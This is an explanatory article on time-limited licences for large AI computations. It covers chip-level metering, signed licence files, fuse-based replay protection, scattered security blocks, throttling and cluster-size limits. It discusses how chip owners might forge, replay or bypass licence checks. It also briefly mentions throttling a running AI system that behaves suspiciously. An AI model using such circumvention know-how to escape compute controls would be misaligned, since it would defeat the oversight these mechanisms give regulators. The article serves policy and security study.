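# Expiring licences for large-scale AI computing

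## What an expiring compute licence is

An expiring compute licence is a time-limited permission to run large computations on the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Any computation above a certain size would require a licence, and a developer whose licence had expired would have to obtain another or stop. In stronger versions of the idea, the chip itself would halt the computation. "Compute" here means the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and an AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for that work, such as Nvidia's H100.

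In their interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) describe the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a design in which a secure processor beside the AI chip enforces updatable rules. They list seven policies that such hardware could enforce, including requiring "a non-expired license to run computations of a certain size range". The list is illustrative, and they do not argue the merits of each policy in detail, so the quoted phrase is closer to a definition of an expiring licence than to a recommendation.

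### Permission, size and expiry

That line combines a permission, a size range and an expiry date, and a rule could contain any one of them without the others.

A licence differs from a cap because it involves permission. A cap sets a limit on the total size of a training run that no one may exceed. With a licence, an office decides whether an applicant may go above the limit, and it can say yes, no, or yes with conditions. In *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, Knight (2024) quotes Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who suggested one such condition: a developer might be able to deploy a model only after running a particular evaluation and scoring above a threshold, for example for safety.

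These proposals usually measure the size of a computation in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it involves. FLOP/s measures how fast hardware performs those operations. If each chip sustains a round 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten thousand chips need about 116 days to complete 10²⁶ FLOP, and a hundred thousand need about 12 days. A rule written in FLOP treats the two runs alike. This makes the rule harder for chips to enforce, because each chip performs only a small part of the work and its own count does not reveal the total.

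A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. US Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set one. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), developers had to report to the federal government any AI system that they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They did not need permission to train it. A licensing rule would use the same kind of threshold but require a licence to exceed it. The phrase "size range" leaves room for tiers, so that a licence for one band of sizes would not cover the next.

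The main reason to have a threshold is to leave small users alone. A company with 16 H100s is far less of a risk than one with 140,000, according to an early forum proposal, and an authority that had to examine both would spend most of its time on harmless cases. The right threshold depends partly on which work it is meant to catch. Training is the long computation in which a model learns from large quantities of data, often across thousands of chips. Running the finished model, called inference, consists of many much smaller computations. A licence for "computations" could in principle cover either, but a threshold high enough to single out frontier training would exclude nearly all inference if the authority counted each request separately.

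A compute licence can expire on a set date or after a set amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues describe the second kind, which unlocks a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator gets a new licence. The holder can save this kind of licence for as long as they like by not using the chip, whereas a licence with an end date runs out even if the chip sits idle.

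### Letting a licence run out

An expiring compute licence lapses unless the regulator renews it, so the regulator can end permission without revoking it. Suppose a regulator comes to believe, halfway through a training run, that the run is dangerous. If the developer holds a permit that stands until revoked, the regulator has to reach a decision, defend it against the developer's objections, and then get the machines switched off, possibly in another country, while the computation continues. If the developer holds an expiring licence, the regulator can let it lapse. Petrie (2024) notes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that regulators could end the use of chips "simply by not re-issuing new licenses".

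An expiring licence moves the burden of acting from the authority to the developer. Work can continue only if the authority keeps renewing the licence, and it must stop if the authority does not respond. That is its appeal to people who fear that governments will be slow, divided or under commercial pressure at the critical moment. It is also a reason for some concern, because a backlog of applications or a lost signing key would stop even a harmless run.

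Non-renewal can also be slow. With a 90-day licence, a regulator that changes its mind on day 10 must wait another 80 days, unless it can also revoke the licence. Shorter terms reduce this delay but add paperwork, and O'Gara and colleagues leave the right amount per licence as an open research question. Petrie and colleagues describe a similar time limit for updating firmware, the low-level software, signed by the manufacturer, that controls a chip. The secure processor could block a chip that had not installed an update within, for example, three months. Under their proposal, the parties in charge could shorten or lengthen that interval as circumstances changed.

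### Legal licences and digital licences

In this literature, "licence" can mean two different things. A legal licence is permission that an authority grants under law, such as an export licence for a shipment of chips. A digital licence is a cryptographically signed message that a chip reads and that permits a limited amount of use. The signature lets the chip tell a genuine message from a forgery. Either kind can exist without the other, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the digital kind is "unrelated to" export approval licences.

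The familiar kind of licence is a legal one with no digital counterpart. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes one for AI developers, who would notify their host government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The compute provider, the company that supplies the machines, would check the notification before granting access. The scientists think this could grow into a licensing system in which developers register before they get large-scale compute. The chips would not change, so they would still run normally if a provider let in an unregistered customer.

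In the opposite case, a digital licence has no public authority behind it. Intel sold such licences through On Demand, a service that let customers switch on selected functions of its Xeon server processors after purchase. Customers could buy a one-time activation or pay for metered use.

On Demand shows that a manufacturer can tie functions of a processor to a licence and charge for them, but it is a rather weak precedent for governing AI. It unlocked additional features, not the whole processor, and the one-time activation never expired. Its customers were ordinary businesses with modest reasons to bypass the licence, whereas a developer shut out of frontier training might spend heavily to do so. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, Intel archived the supporting code in November 2025 and removed most of the documents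 from its website, which suggests that it has abandoned the programme. Buyers had complained about paying extra for circuits already in the processors they owned.

The most relevant proposals combine the two kinds of licence. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) suggests firmware updates for exported AI chips that would tie an "operating license" on the hardware to the terms of the export licence. The law would set the terms, and the chip would stop working if its owner broke them and the authority withheld the next key. Engineers call the technical part offline licensing. The chip stops or slows down unless it has a current digital licence, which it can check without a live network connection.

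Petrie and colleagues argue that rules on the chip can prevent a violation, whereas a government can fine or prosecute those who compute without permission only afterwards. They add that some violations might have consequences so far-reaching that nobody could recover from them or punish anyone for them. The argument is sound, but it does not settle the choice between law and hardware, because a cloud provider that checks a customer's papers before switching on the machines also prevents violations, provided the provider is honest and the customer has to rent.

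### Why compute attracts regulators

The main inputs to an AI system are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information that people can copy and send anywhere, while compute comes as hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board bases its case for governing AI through compute on this difference.

Large-scale development is detectable because it needs big clusters of chips in data centres. Compute is excludable, meaning one party can keep another from having it, though the scientists add that this also makes it contested, as existing export controls on chips show. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can measure operations per second, memory, or the connections between devices, whereas a rule about "dangerous algorithms" would have no comparable unit.

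Frontier developers also cannot easily do without compute. By the board's figures, the compute used to train frontier systems has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. This agrees with O'Gara and colleagues, who report growth of more than fourfold a year for the largest training runs. They wrote in 2025 that a typical frontier training effort used more than 100,000 H100s or the equivalent.

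Few firms make these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN board. Nvidia leads in design, and a small group of firms, including ASML, supplies the manufacturing equipment. Most of these companies are based in the United States or countries allied with it, so a handful of governments could in principle require a licence check in nearly every new frontier chip. The burden on everyone else might be small. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023.

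All of this makes compute convenient to regulate, but it isn't evidence that work using more compute is more dangerous.

### Where the idea came from

*One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* (porby, 2023), a June 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a version in which machine-learning chips would disable themselves unless they received a periodic "green light" from a regulator. (GPUs, or graphics processors, are the most common type of AI chip.) The regulator would stop sending it if an owner refused an audit or could not document how the hardware had changed hands. Porby pointed out that Nvidia already used software licensing to steer data-centre customers towards its more expensive products, and thought the idea was almost certainly not new.

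The discussion below the post anticipated much of what came later. One reader objected that a chip that had to contact a remote server would be useless in facilities cut off from the internet for security, and that whoever controlled the approvals could shut down critical infrastructure. Another replied that the chip needed no outside connection, because an operator could carry in a small signed file stating the hardware's ID and how long the licence was valid. This solves the connection problem, but whoever controls the approvals could still shut down the infrastructure.

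Think tanks took up the idea within months. Knight reports that around the same time the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, and the security startup Mithril Security built a demonstration in which an Intel processor's security module restricted unauthorised use of an AI model, though not the chip's capacity to compute. In January 2024 CNAS proposed operating licences that a manufacturer or regulator would renew periodically, comparing them to the product keys that unlock commercial software. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND proposed a licensing mechanism for AI chips in the same period. Petrie credits both groups with the idea and followed in April with a detailed design that could run on existing chips through a firmware update.

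The FlexHEG proposals added computation size to the idea of a licence. In July 2024, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) gave two examples of rules that a chip might enforce: limits on the type and size of computations, and compliance with a licensing scheme. A month later, the interim report combined the two in its line about a non-expired licence.

The group of authors is small. James Petrie wrote the April design and co-wrote both the FlexHEG interim report and the 2025 survey with O'Gara. Kulp is also an author of that survey, and Onni Aarne worked on both the CNAS report and FlexHEG. Their agreement that the scheme is feasible should therefore count as closer to one informed opinion than to four.

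### Three positions

Some people want expiring licences in order to restrain frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They see the licences as what *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls a "controllable pause button", which governments or international bodies could use to halt large-scale development even after the chips are in use. Others would license chip buyers, cloud customers or developers through ordinary law, and would rely on companies, inspectors and courts to enforce the terms instead of a lock on the chip. Opponents of any compute licensing argue that the size of a computation is a poor guide to its danger, and that the power to withhold permission to compute is itself dangerous.

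## How a chip checks, spends and renews a licence

A regulator can stop a chip by withholding a licence only if the chip cannot run without one. O'Gara and colleagues, building on work at RAND, divide the mechanism into three components: a digital licence, a meter that counts the chip's work against it, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip once the count reaches the licensed amount.

Secure boot, a common feature of personal computers, works in a similar way. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware each time the machine starts, and prevents the machine from starting if the signature is wrong. O'Gara and colleagues class this as an extreme throttling action. Secure boot checks only at startup, so a machine that passes can run for months without another check. Offline licensing adds a quantity that the chip uses up, so the chip has to repeat the check while the machine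 is on.

### What the meter counts

O'Gara and colleagues, adapting the RAND report, list seven quantities that a chip could meter and the kind of work each one identifies. A chip could also meter elapsed time or the time it is switched on.

| Quantity metered | Work it picks out |
|---|---|
| Floating-point operations | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Integer operations | High-speed matrix multiplication |
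| Data moved to and from memory | Handling of model weights, intermediate results and batches of data |
| Data sent over fast links between chips | Training or inference spread over several chips |
| Data sent over the connection to the host computer | Saving copies of a model, distributed training, loading data |
| Energy | How heavily the hardware is in use |
| Clock cycles | How heavily the hardware is in use |

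Counting operations comes closest to what a compute threshold measures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes this, with a central authority setting quotas in FLOP. But an AI chip does several kinds of arithmetic at very different speeds. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists Nvidia's peak figures for the A100, the generation before the H100: 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers. A meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss the integer operations. A licence measured in operations would therefore need a counter on every unit that multiplies and a rule for adding up the counts.

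Measuring a licence in joules avoids that problem, since every kind of work draws power, but the measurement can be only as accurate as the energy counter. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Nvidia's documentation gives an accuracy of plus or minus 5 per cent for power readings on two much older chip generations, but gives no accuracy figure for the total-energy counter on the A100's processor.

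O'Gara and colleagues point out that modern GPUs already track many of these quantities. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that current commercial GPUs lack trustworthy or tamper-evident ways of monitoring their use, so anyone other than the owner may not be able to rely on the readings. This is unsurprising, because until now owners have had no motive to falsify them.

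In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposes metering clock cycles, the ticks of the signal that paces a chip's circuits. He wants only to switch chips on or off, so he only needs a record of how long each chip has been in use. Clock cycles are the closest proxy for that time, and every AI chip can count them. A chip probably also has several clocks, so firmware could compare their readings to detect tampering.

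O'Gara and colleagues go further and call cycles an effective proxy for the operations used in training. That seems generous, because by the A100 figures a chip can do 32 times as many 8-bit operations as 32-bit ones in the same second, and cycles pass even when the arithmetic units are idle. A cycle count therefore gives an upper limit on the work a chip can have done, which is enough for an on-off rule but not for a rule about the size of a computation.

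A chip's owner gains if the meter runs slow, whatever unit it counts, and interfering with a signal wire might slow it. Petrie's defence, which he credits to the RAND group, is for the chip to take several readings and check that they agree. If they don't, the chip discards the rest of its allowance, because otherwise the owner could keep experimenting without penalty.

### From start-up to halt

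The licence in Petrie's 2024 design is a small file. It contains a device ID, which identifies the one chip that may use it; a licence ID, which works as a serial number; and a usage allowance, which in his sample is 10¹⁵ clock cycles. The issuer signs all of this with its private key.

The file has no expiry date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes including one, alongside an allowance in either FLOP or clock time. Dates are harder to enforce than counts. A chip can count its own cycles without outside help, but if it takes the date from its host computer, it relies on a machine that the owner controls. A dated licence therefore needs a clock that the owner cannot reset.

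When the chip powers on, secure boot runs first. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and compares the firmware's version number with a stored minimum. Both tests are needed because the licence check is itself part of the firmware, so an owner who could load altered firmware, or an old version from before licensing, would bypass the scheme.

The firmware then searches the chip's non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, for a licence that passes four tests:

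1. The device ID matches the chip's own.
2. The licence ID is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. The allowance is a reasonable number (a negative one fails, for example).
4. The signature fits the contents of the file when checked against the issuer's public key, a copy of which is in the firmware.

If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message, requests a licence and does no computation until it gets one. If a licence passes, the chip stores the licence ID as used and adds the allowance to its meter. The owner can then run anything on the chip.

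The meter counts down with each cycle, and the firmware repeatedly checks whether it has reached zero. Petrie proposes tying these checks to operations that are frequent and hard to disable, because otherwise an owner might find a way to use the chip without triggering them. At zero, the chip halts and searches for a licence again. The interruption is short if another licence is already in memory, so he suggests that chips store several.

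All this is probably simpler than what Nvidia did in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its processors, because licensing firmware does not have to distinguish one type of work from another. The drawback of this simple design is that the meter loses its reading when the chip loses power, so the owner loses whatever remains of a licence already in use. To preserve the remainder, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite but its owner cannot.

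The sample licence would last 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) seconds, or about 6.8 days, on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, and 8.2 days on an A100 running at 1.41 billion. In the 116-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on ten thousand chips, each chip would use 17 sample licences at the faster clock rate, and the cluster would use 170,000. Software would have to handle nearly all of them. The issuer would have 16 chances to end the run after it began, provided it had not sent out the later licences in advance.

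### Forged, shared and reused licences

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* names forgery as a key enforcement risk. Digital signatures are a good defence because only the holder of the private key can produce a valid one, and changing a single digit of the allowance would invalidate the old signature. The private key must stay secret, though, and the chip's owner must not be able to replace the public key on the chip with their own. Petrie prevents this replacement by putting the public key inside the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it. This makes the manufacturer's signing key as sensitive as the issuer's, since anyone who obtained it could sign firmware with no licence check.

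Sharing one licence among thousands of chips is also fairly easy to prevent, because each licence works only on the chip whose device ID it carries. The ID has to be very hard to alter. If a chip was made without a unique ID, the firmware could generate one at random and store it in secure memory.

Reuse is harder to prevent because the owner can keep as many copies of the licence file as they like, so the chip needs a record of what it has already spent. Under Petrie's rule that each licence ID must exceed the last, the chip has to store only one number. But that number must survive a power cut, and an attacker with access to ordinary flash memory can usually write to it from outside. Signing the record does not prevent a replay attack, in which the owner copies the memory before loading a licence, uses the licence, and then restores the copy with its genuine old signature.

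The remedy is memory that cannot return to an earlier state. Chips already use eFuses, tiny fuses that can be blown once and never restored, to store the minimum firmware version for secure boot. The same kind of memory could count licences. Recording each new licence would mean blowing at least one more fuse, so a chip with a hundred spare fuses could accept at most a hundred licences in its lifetime. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits of this kind. Nvidia's public documents imply that the H100 has such memory but do not make clear how much of it is free.

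If a chip had 100 spare bits and a working life of five years, an issuer could relicense it only about every 18 days, so each licence would have to cover about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles. A hundred licences of the sample size would last only 1.9 years. With ten spare bits, each licence would have to last six months.

Restarts use up the fuses faster. A power cut wipes out the remaining allowance, so the chip has to load another licence when it comes back, which blows another fuse. A chip restarted once a week would use up 100 fuses in under two years, however large its licences were. After that, the firmware could not record another licence. The designers would have to choose between two unattractive options for such a chip: locking it for good or letting it accept old licences again.

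Petrie's fallback for chips without suitable memory does not use the fuses. At start-up the chip generates a usage request containing random data, the owner forwards it, and the issuer signs it if it has authorised the chip. The chip accepts only a reply to that request, so an old reply cannot be reused. Petrie notes that this makes the system more complex. A chip using this method also cannot restart without a new reply from the issuer, whereas a chip with stored licences can.

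Owners might also stockpile licences in case the issuer stops granting them. The issuer could guard against this by requiring attestation, a signed statement by the chip about its own state, and refusing further licences until the chip attests that it has used the earlier ones.

Some developers "air-gap" their data centres, cutting them off from outside networks for security. The operator of such a site could collect its chips' device IDs and send them to the issuer, most simply by email, along with any other information the application required, such as the chips' location and purpose. The issuer could return the signed licences on a physical drive. In the version with stored licences, the issuer needs the device IDs only once. After that, data only has to enter the site, unless the issuer also asks for attestations. In the version with random requests, the operator has to send new data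 out at every restart.

Renewal can also be made conditional. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests requiring a chip to report its activity or location, or to comply with limits built into it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which renewal does little more than confirm that a certificate was received. Chips periodically send out certificates that help to account for their work, and they lose some functions if no confirmation arrives in time. An owner who withheld an incriminating certificate would therefore lose performance.

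### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware design gives each chip a single licence check, so an attacker who defeats it can use the whole chip without a licence. CNAS would harden the check by moving it to a dedicated security module, but an attacker would still have only one module to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block checks licences independently, keeps its own allowance and controls a small but essential part of the chip's work.

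That part can be very simple. In Petrie's minimum example, a block contains a switch that sends data left if the first bit of the address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the block has no allowance left, the switch stops working and the computation around it goes wrong. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the switches inside them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual position in computer security, where the defender must succeed every time and the attacker only once.

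Each block's allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a nonce, a single-use random number, which the chip passes to the issuer, probably through the owner. The issuer signs a licence valid only for that nonce. The block verifies the signature, adds a fixed amount to its allowance, and then subtracts one for each operation it allows. The fallback in the 2024 design uses much the same exchange, but here thousands of circuits each carry it out separately.

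Because a block starts from zero, it doesn't need a protected record of past licences. An old licence does not fit a new nonce, and a power cut returns the block to its locked state. The block also holds no secret to steal, since its only key is the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer builds into the circuit. Petrie calls the arrangement a deadman's switch. The chip has to switch off when no new licence arrives, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place.

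Each block counts the operations that pass through it, and some blocks are busier than others. If every block received the same allowance, the busiest would run out first and spoil the computation while the rest still had plenty left. The issuer or designer would have to adjust the allowances to account for this.

The circuits are small. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or about 36,000 transistors. Petrie estimates that each block needs 40,000 transistors once the random number generator and other parts are included. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100, which matches his own figure.

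Another of his figures does not match its stated inputs. To show that nonces will not repeat, he estimates how many licences the issuer will have signed after five years, assuming a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day. He gives the result as 36 × 10¹², but these inputs give 3.65 × 10¹², about a tenth of that. Reaching the printed number would take 10,000 blocks per chip. The error does not affect his conclusion, because a 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. The chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 10⁻²⁵ with the printed count and 10⁻²⁶ with the corrected one.

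The number of blocks matters more for communication. Petrie estimates that a chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks at 16 bytes each. Ten thousand blocks would need 160 kilobytes. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then send out 16 gigabytes of random numbers at every renewal, and guards at an air-gapped site could not easily distinguish them from encrypted stolen data. Petrie acknowledges this risk of leaking data. It seems to be a disadvantage compared with the 2024 licences, which an operator can carry in without carrying anything out.

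Because any one type of block might have an undiscovered flaw, he would mix several types on the same chip:

- One type needs no random numbers. It builds each nonce from a block ID and a licence counter, and it permanently sets one bit of memory per licence. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 bits in every such block, far more than the spare fuses in the firmware design. Setting a bit also takes a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to cut off.
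- Another replaces the public key with a secret key that the block and the issuer share. This guards against a future quantum computer that could break public-key signatures, but it puts a secret on the chip for someone to extract.
- A third uses no cryptography. The manufacturer gives each block 10,000 secret bits, which the issuer also knows. Each nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence must state their values.

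The last type gets weaker with use, because every licence reveals some of the secret. After 100 licences an attacker might know as many as 5,000 of the bits, which is half of them. Petrie estimates that the attacker would then know 25 of any 50 bits and need about 2²⁵ attempts to guess the rest, which would take roughly a year at one second each. That estimate looks too high if the attacker can keep requesting new nonces, because some nonces will select mostly known bits. The chance of success then averages (3/4)⁵⁰ per attempt, or about one in 1.8 million, so guessing would take weeks. More secret bits or fewer licences would lengthen the attack, and the attacker would still have to get past every other type of block.

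These blocks are only proposals, and manufacturers would have to design them into future chips. Their logic is mostly sound, but that doesn't establish whether they would survive a determined physical attack.

### What happens at expiry

In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that fails to renew its licence eventually halts. This is the obvious choice for an issuer trying to stop a dangerous run, and it leaves little room for argument about whether the developer has complied. But it is harsh on everyone else, because the chips in a large training run depend on one another's results, and a few that failed to renew could hold up thousands that renewed. A halt also stops any other work the chip was doing.

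The reduced capacity that O'Gara and colleagues offer as an alternative could mean that a chip loses one capability, such as fast memory transfers, or that it keeps all of them at a lower level. The researchers add that nobody yet understands well enough how an owner might get around such limits on current chips.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) gives the most detailed design for a partial slowdown. The design slows a GPU by restricting the flow of data to its processing cores. The cores draw on small "shared" memories close by, then on a larger L2 cache, and then on main memory, which is slower still. The paper proposes four controls: shrinking the usable part of the L2 cache, delaying each request to it, limiting how often it can respond, and letting the cores reach fewer sections of shared memory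 at once. Each control has several settings, so the slowdown can be slight or severe.

They tested these controls in a simulator that models an A100 cycle by cycle. Nobody has built a chip with them. The simulator ran language-model inference, which has two phases. In "prefill", the model processes the whole prompt at once, and in "decode", it generates the answer piece by piece. The figures below show how far performance fell when each resource was cut to an eighth of normal or, for the delay, when the waiting time rose eightfold.

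| Control at its strongest setting | Fall in prefill performance | Fall in decode performance |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% |
| Slower L2 responses | 66% | 19% |
| Less access to shared memory | 63% | 17% |

No single control works well on both phases. Prefill reuses the same data many times and slows down when the cache is too small to hold it, whereas decode spends much of its time waiting for memory and slows down when that wait gets longer. A chip would need at least two of the controls to slow all inference. Most pairs have less effect together than their separate effects would suggest, because one bottleneck hides the other, though in a few pairs each bottleneck makes the other worse. Ma and Forzani found the same overall pattern when they estimated complete inference runs for DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B.

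The four controls add negligible hardware. The largest adds 10,680 one-bit storage elements to the chip, and the shared-memory control adds none. A control changes its setting in one cycle, and performance settles at the new level within about 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. The paper converts 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock rate they take 57 microseconds, which is nearly a thousand times faster.

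Perhaps the most useful result for licensing is that the memory controls slowed language models much more than most other programs. Ma and Forzani tested six other kinds of GPU program, from scientific computing, graphics and format conversion, and the only exception was a simulation program that also relies on shared memory. Switching off processing cores hurt the performance of nearly every program. With the memory controls, a hospital or weather service whose licence had lapsed through a clerical error might therefore keep much of its ordinary computing.

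There are two reasons for caution in applying these results to expiring licences. First, the paper does not simulate training, the main target of most licensing proposals. Training consists largely of big matrix multiplications, so it would probably respond more like prefill than decode, but this is a guess. Second, a chip that loses 80 per cent of its performance still does a fifth of the work, so a developer with five times as many chips, or five times as much time, could in principle finish the same run.

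Ma and Forzani also had a different purpose, which was to restrain an AI system that begins to behave suspiciously while it is running. In their scheme, the chip slows down when a detector on it or a trusted authority outside it sends a signal. They recognise that someone might try to block a signal from outside. A licensing scheme would instead have to make the slow setting the default and require a current licence to lift it. The issuer could then choose degrees of restriction, for instance by cutting a chip to half speed for the first week after its licence lapses and to its lowest setting after that.

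## How a licence can depend on the size of a computation

A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, running at 40 per cent of that, performs about 10²¹ FLOP in a month, whether it is in a hospital's eight-chip server or in a cluster of 100,000 chips that together reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the same month. Because the chip's meter shows the same reading in both places, an authority with only an on-off licence would have to license the hospital too, or rely on the owner's account of what each chip was doing.

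The owner's account of how its chips are being used may be unreliable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with its own data centre that claims 80 per cent of the chips are serving users, when it is using the whole facility for one training run. The developer could also present the stages of one long run as several unrelated runs.

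The FlexHEG proposals contain two remedies. One limits how many chips can work together, and the other tracks the work across chips and keeps a running total of the computation.

### Small clusters without a licence

Frontier training depends on fast links between chips, so a rule that restricts those links also restricts the size of a training run. Gabriel Kulp's group at RAND used this idea in its "fixed set" proposal. The chips in a set would exchange data at full speed, but their connections outside the set would be so slow that combining several sets for one training run would be impractical. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the chips would also test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they found any.

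Petrie and colleagues adapted the idea for FlexHEG and let the owner choose which chips to link. By default, each chip communicates with other chips only very slowly. An owner who wants a cluster submits a list of chips, and their secure processors confirm that they all have the same list and that the chips' combined speed is below a set limit in FLOP/s. The processors then open the fast links within the cluster. Traffic to the outside must still be slow, but only on average over several days, so the owner can load a dataset quickly at the start and move the results out at the end. Backups could leave at full speed if they were encrypted so that only the same cluster could decrypt them.

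A cluster of 1,000 chips, each running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, performs 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It would need 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years, to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A regulator worried about runs of that size could exempt such clusters from licensing, provided that nobody could usefully combine them. Ten clusters joined without loss of efficiency would need 290 days, and a hundred would need 29.

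A hundred such clusters have a combined peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Executive Order 14110 required cloud providers to report clusters above that speed if the network was faster than 100 gigabits a second. A later order revoked it in January 2025. A limit of 1,000 chips would therefore be a hundred times lower than the order's threshold, though it would only determine who needs a licence.

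Petrie and colleagues would set the limit conservatively, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they cut the requirement for some dangerous model from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, an unlicensed cluster of 1,000 chips could train it in 290 days. But there is little to gain from setting the limit below the speed of clusters that people can already build from chips without a secure processor.

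The scheme then depends on how slow the outside links are, because conventional training exchanges updates at every step. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so a full set of updates is 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An H100's fast links, at 900 gigabytes a second, can transfer that in about a second. At 10 megabytes a second (a figure chosen only for illustration), the transfer takes more than 22 hours.

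However, researchers are developing training methods that exchange much less data. O'Gara and colleagues expect these methods to weaken limits on cluster size more than they weaken ordinary offline licensing, which stops a chip regardless of what the other chips are doing. A licence that applies only above a certain cluster size has the same weakness as a cluster limit. If several clusters train on different data and only have to swap averaged updates, an attacker could connect them through a few compromised devices without modifying every chip.

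Hardware failures are a more mundane difficulty. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's training run for this model, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that Meta blamed hardware for 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. At the same rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have an interruption about every two days. Not every interruption means a dead chip, but the owner must be able to replace dead chips without gaining a way to enlarge the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open research question.

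They also describe a looser alternative, the adjustable cap, which suits licensing better. The cap limits how many other chips each chip may communicate with, and only an authority such as a regulator can raise it. The chips check the cap periodically and cut back their connections if the authority has lowered it. An expiring licence could use the same method to give a developer, for example, a cap of 50,000 chips for 90 days, after which the chips could operate only in small clusters until the developer renewed the licence.

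### The FlexHEG hardware

Either remedy fails if the owner can feed a chip false information about its partners or remove the part that checks them. FlexHEG therefore surrounds the AI chip with additional hardware.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls the secure processor the guarantee processor and places it between the AI chip and the outside, where it can read all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. Ideally its design would be open source, so that parties who distrust one another could all inspect it. The processor doesn't have to enforce anything and could just produce signed statements about the chip's work.

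To enforce a rule, the processor also needs an interlock, a control point on the chip's data path that can hold back data or instructions. Petrie and Aarne favour this arrangement because the processor can treat the AI chip as a black box and does not have to rely on the chip's own record of what it received. But the interlock must keep up with the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips and 128 over its connection to the wider network, so an interlock further from the chip has less traffic to handle.

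Petrie and Aarne would start with the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Other manufacturers can supply it, as Amazon does for its own systems. But Nvidia's NVL72 rack joins 72 chips through separate links that bypass this component, so an interlock there could not detect data moving within the rack. To monitor that work, it would have to read the chips' memory or counters. This limitation is probably tolerable for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, since 72 chips like those in the earlier example would need about 110 years to perform that much computation.

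Encrypted links let the processors control which chips work together. O'Gara and colleagues explain that this is hard to do otherwise because management software can monitor the whole cluster but may be easy to tamper with, while an individual chip or switch can monitor only its immediate neighbours. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the developer declares which chips will communicate. Each secure processor looks up the public keys of its approved partners, generates a random key for its own outgoing data, and sends that key, encrypted, to those partners. Other chips cannot read the data. The processors could look up the public keys in a local table or request them from an outside authority. The authority could refuse or attach a time limit, so this step would be a natural place for a licence check.

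Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3 per cent of its computing power, and that encrypting its memory traffic as well would take another 11 per cent. Their procedure saves effort by using one key per sender instead of one per pair of chips. But an attacker who broke into a single chip could then read, and perhaps forge, messages from every chip that had sent it a key.

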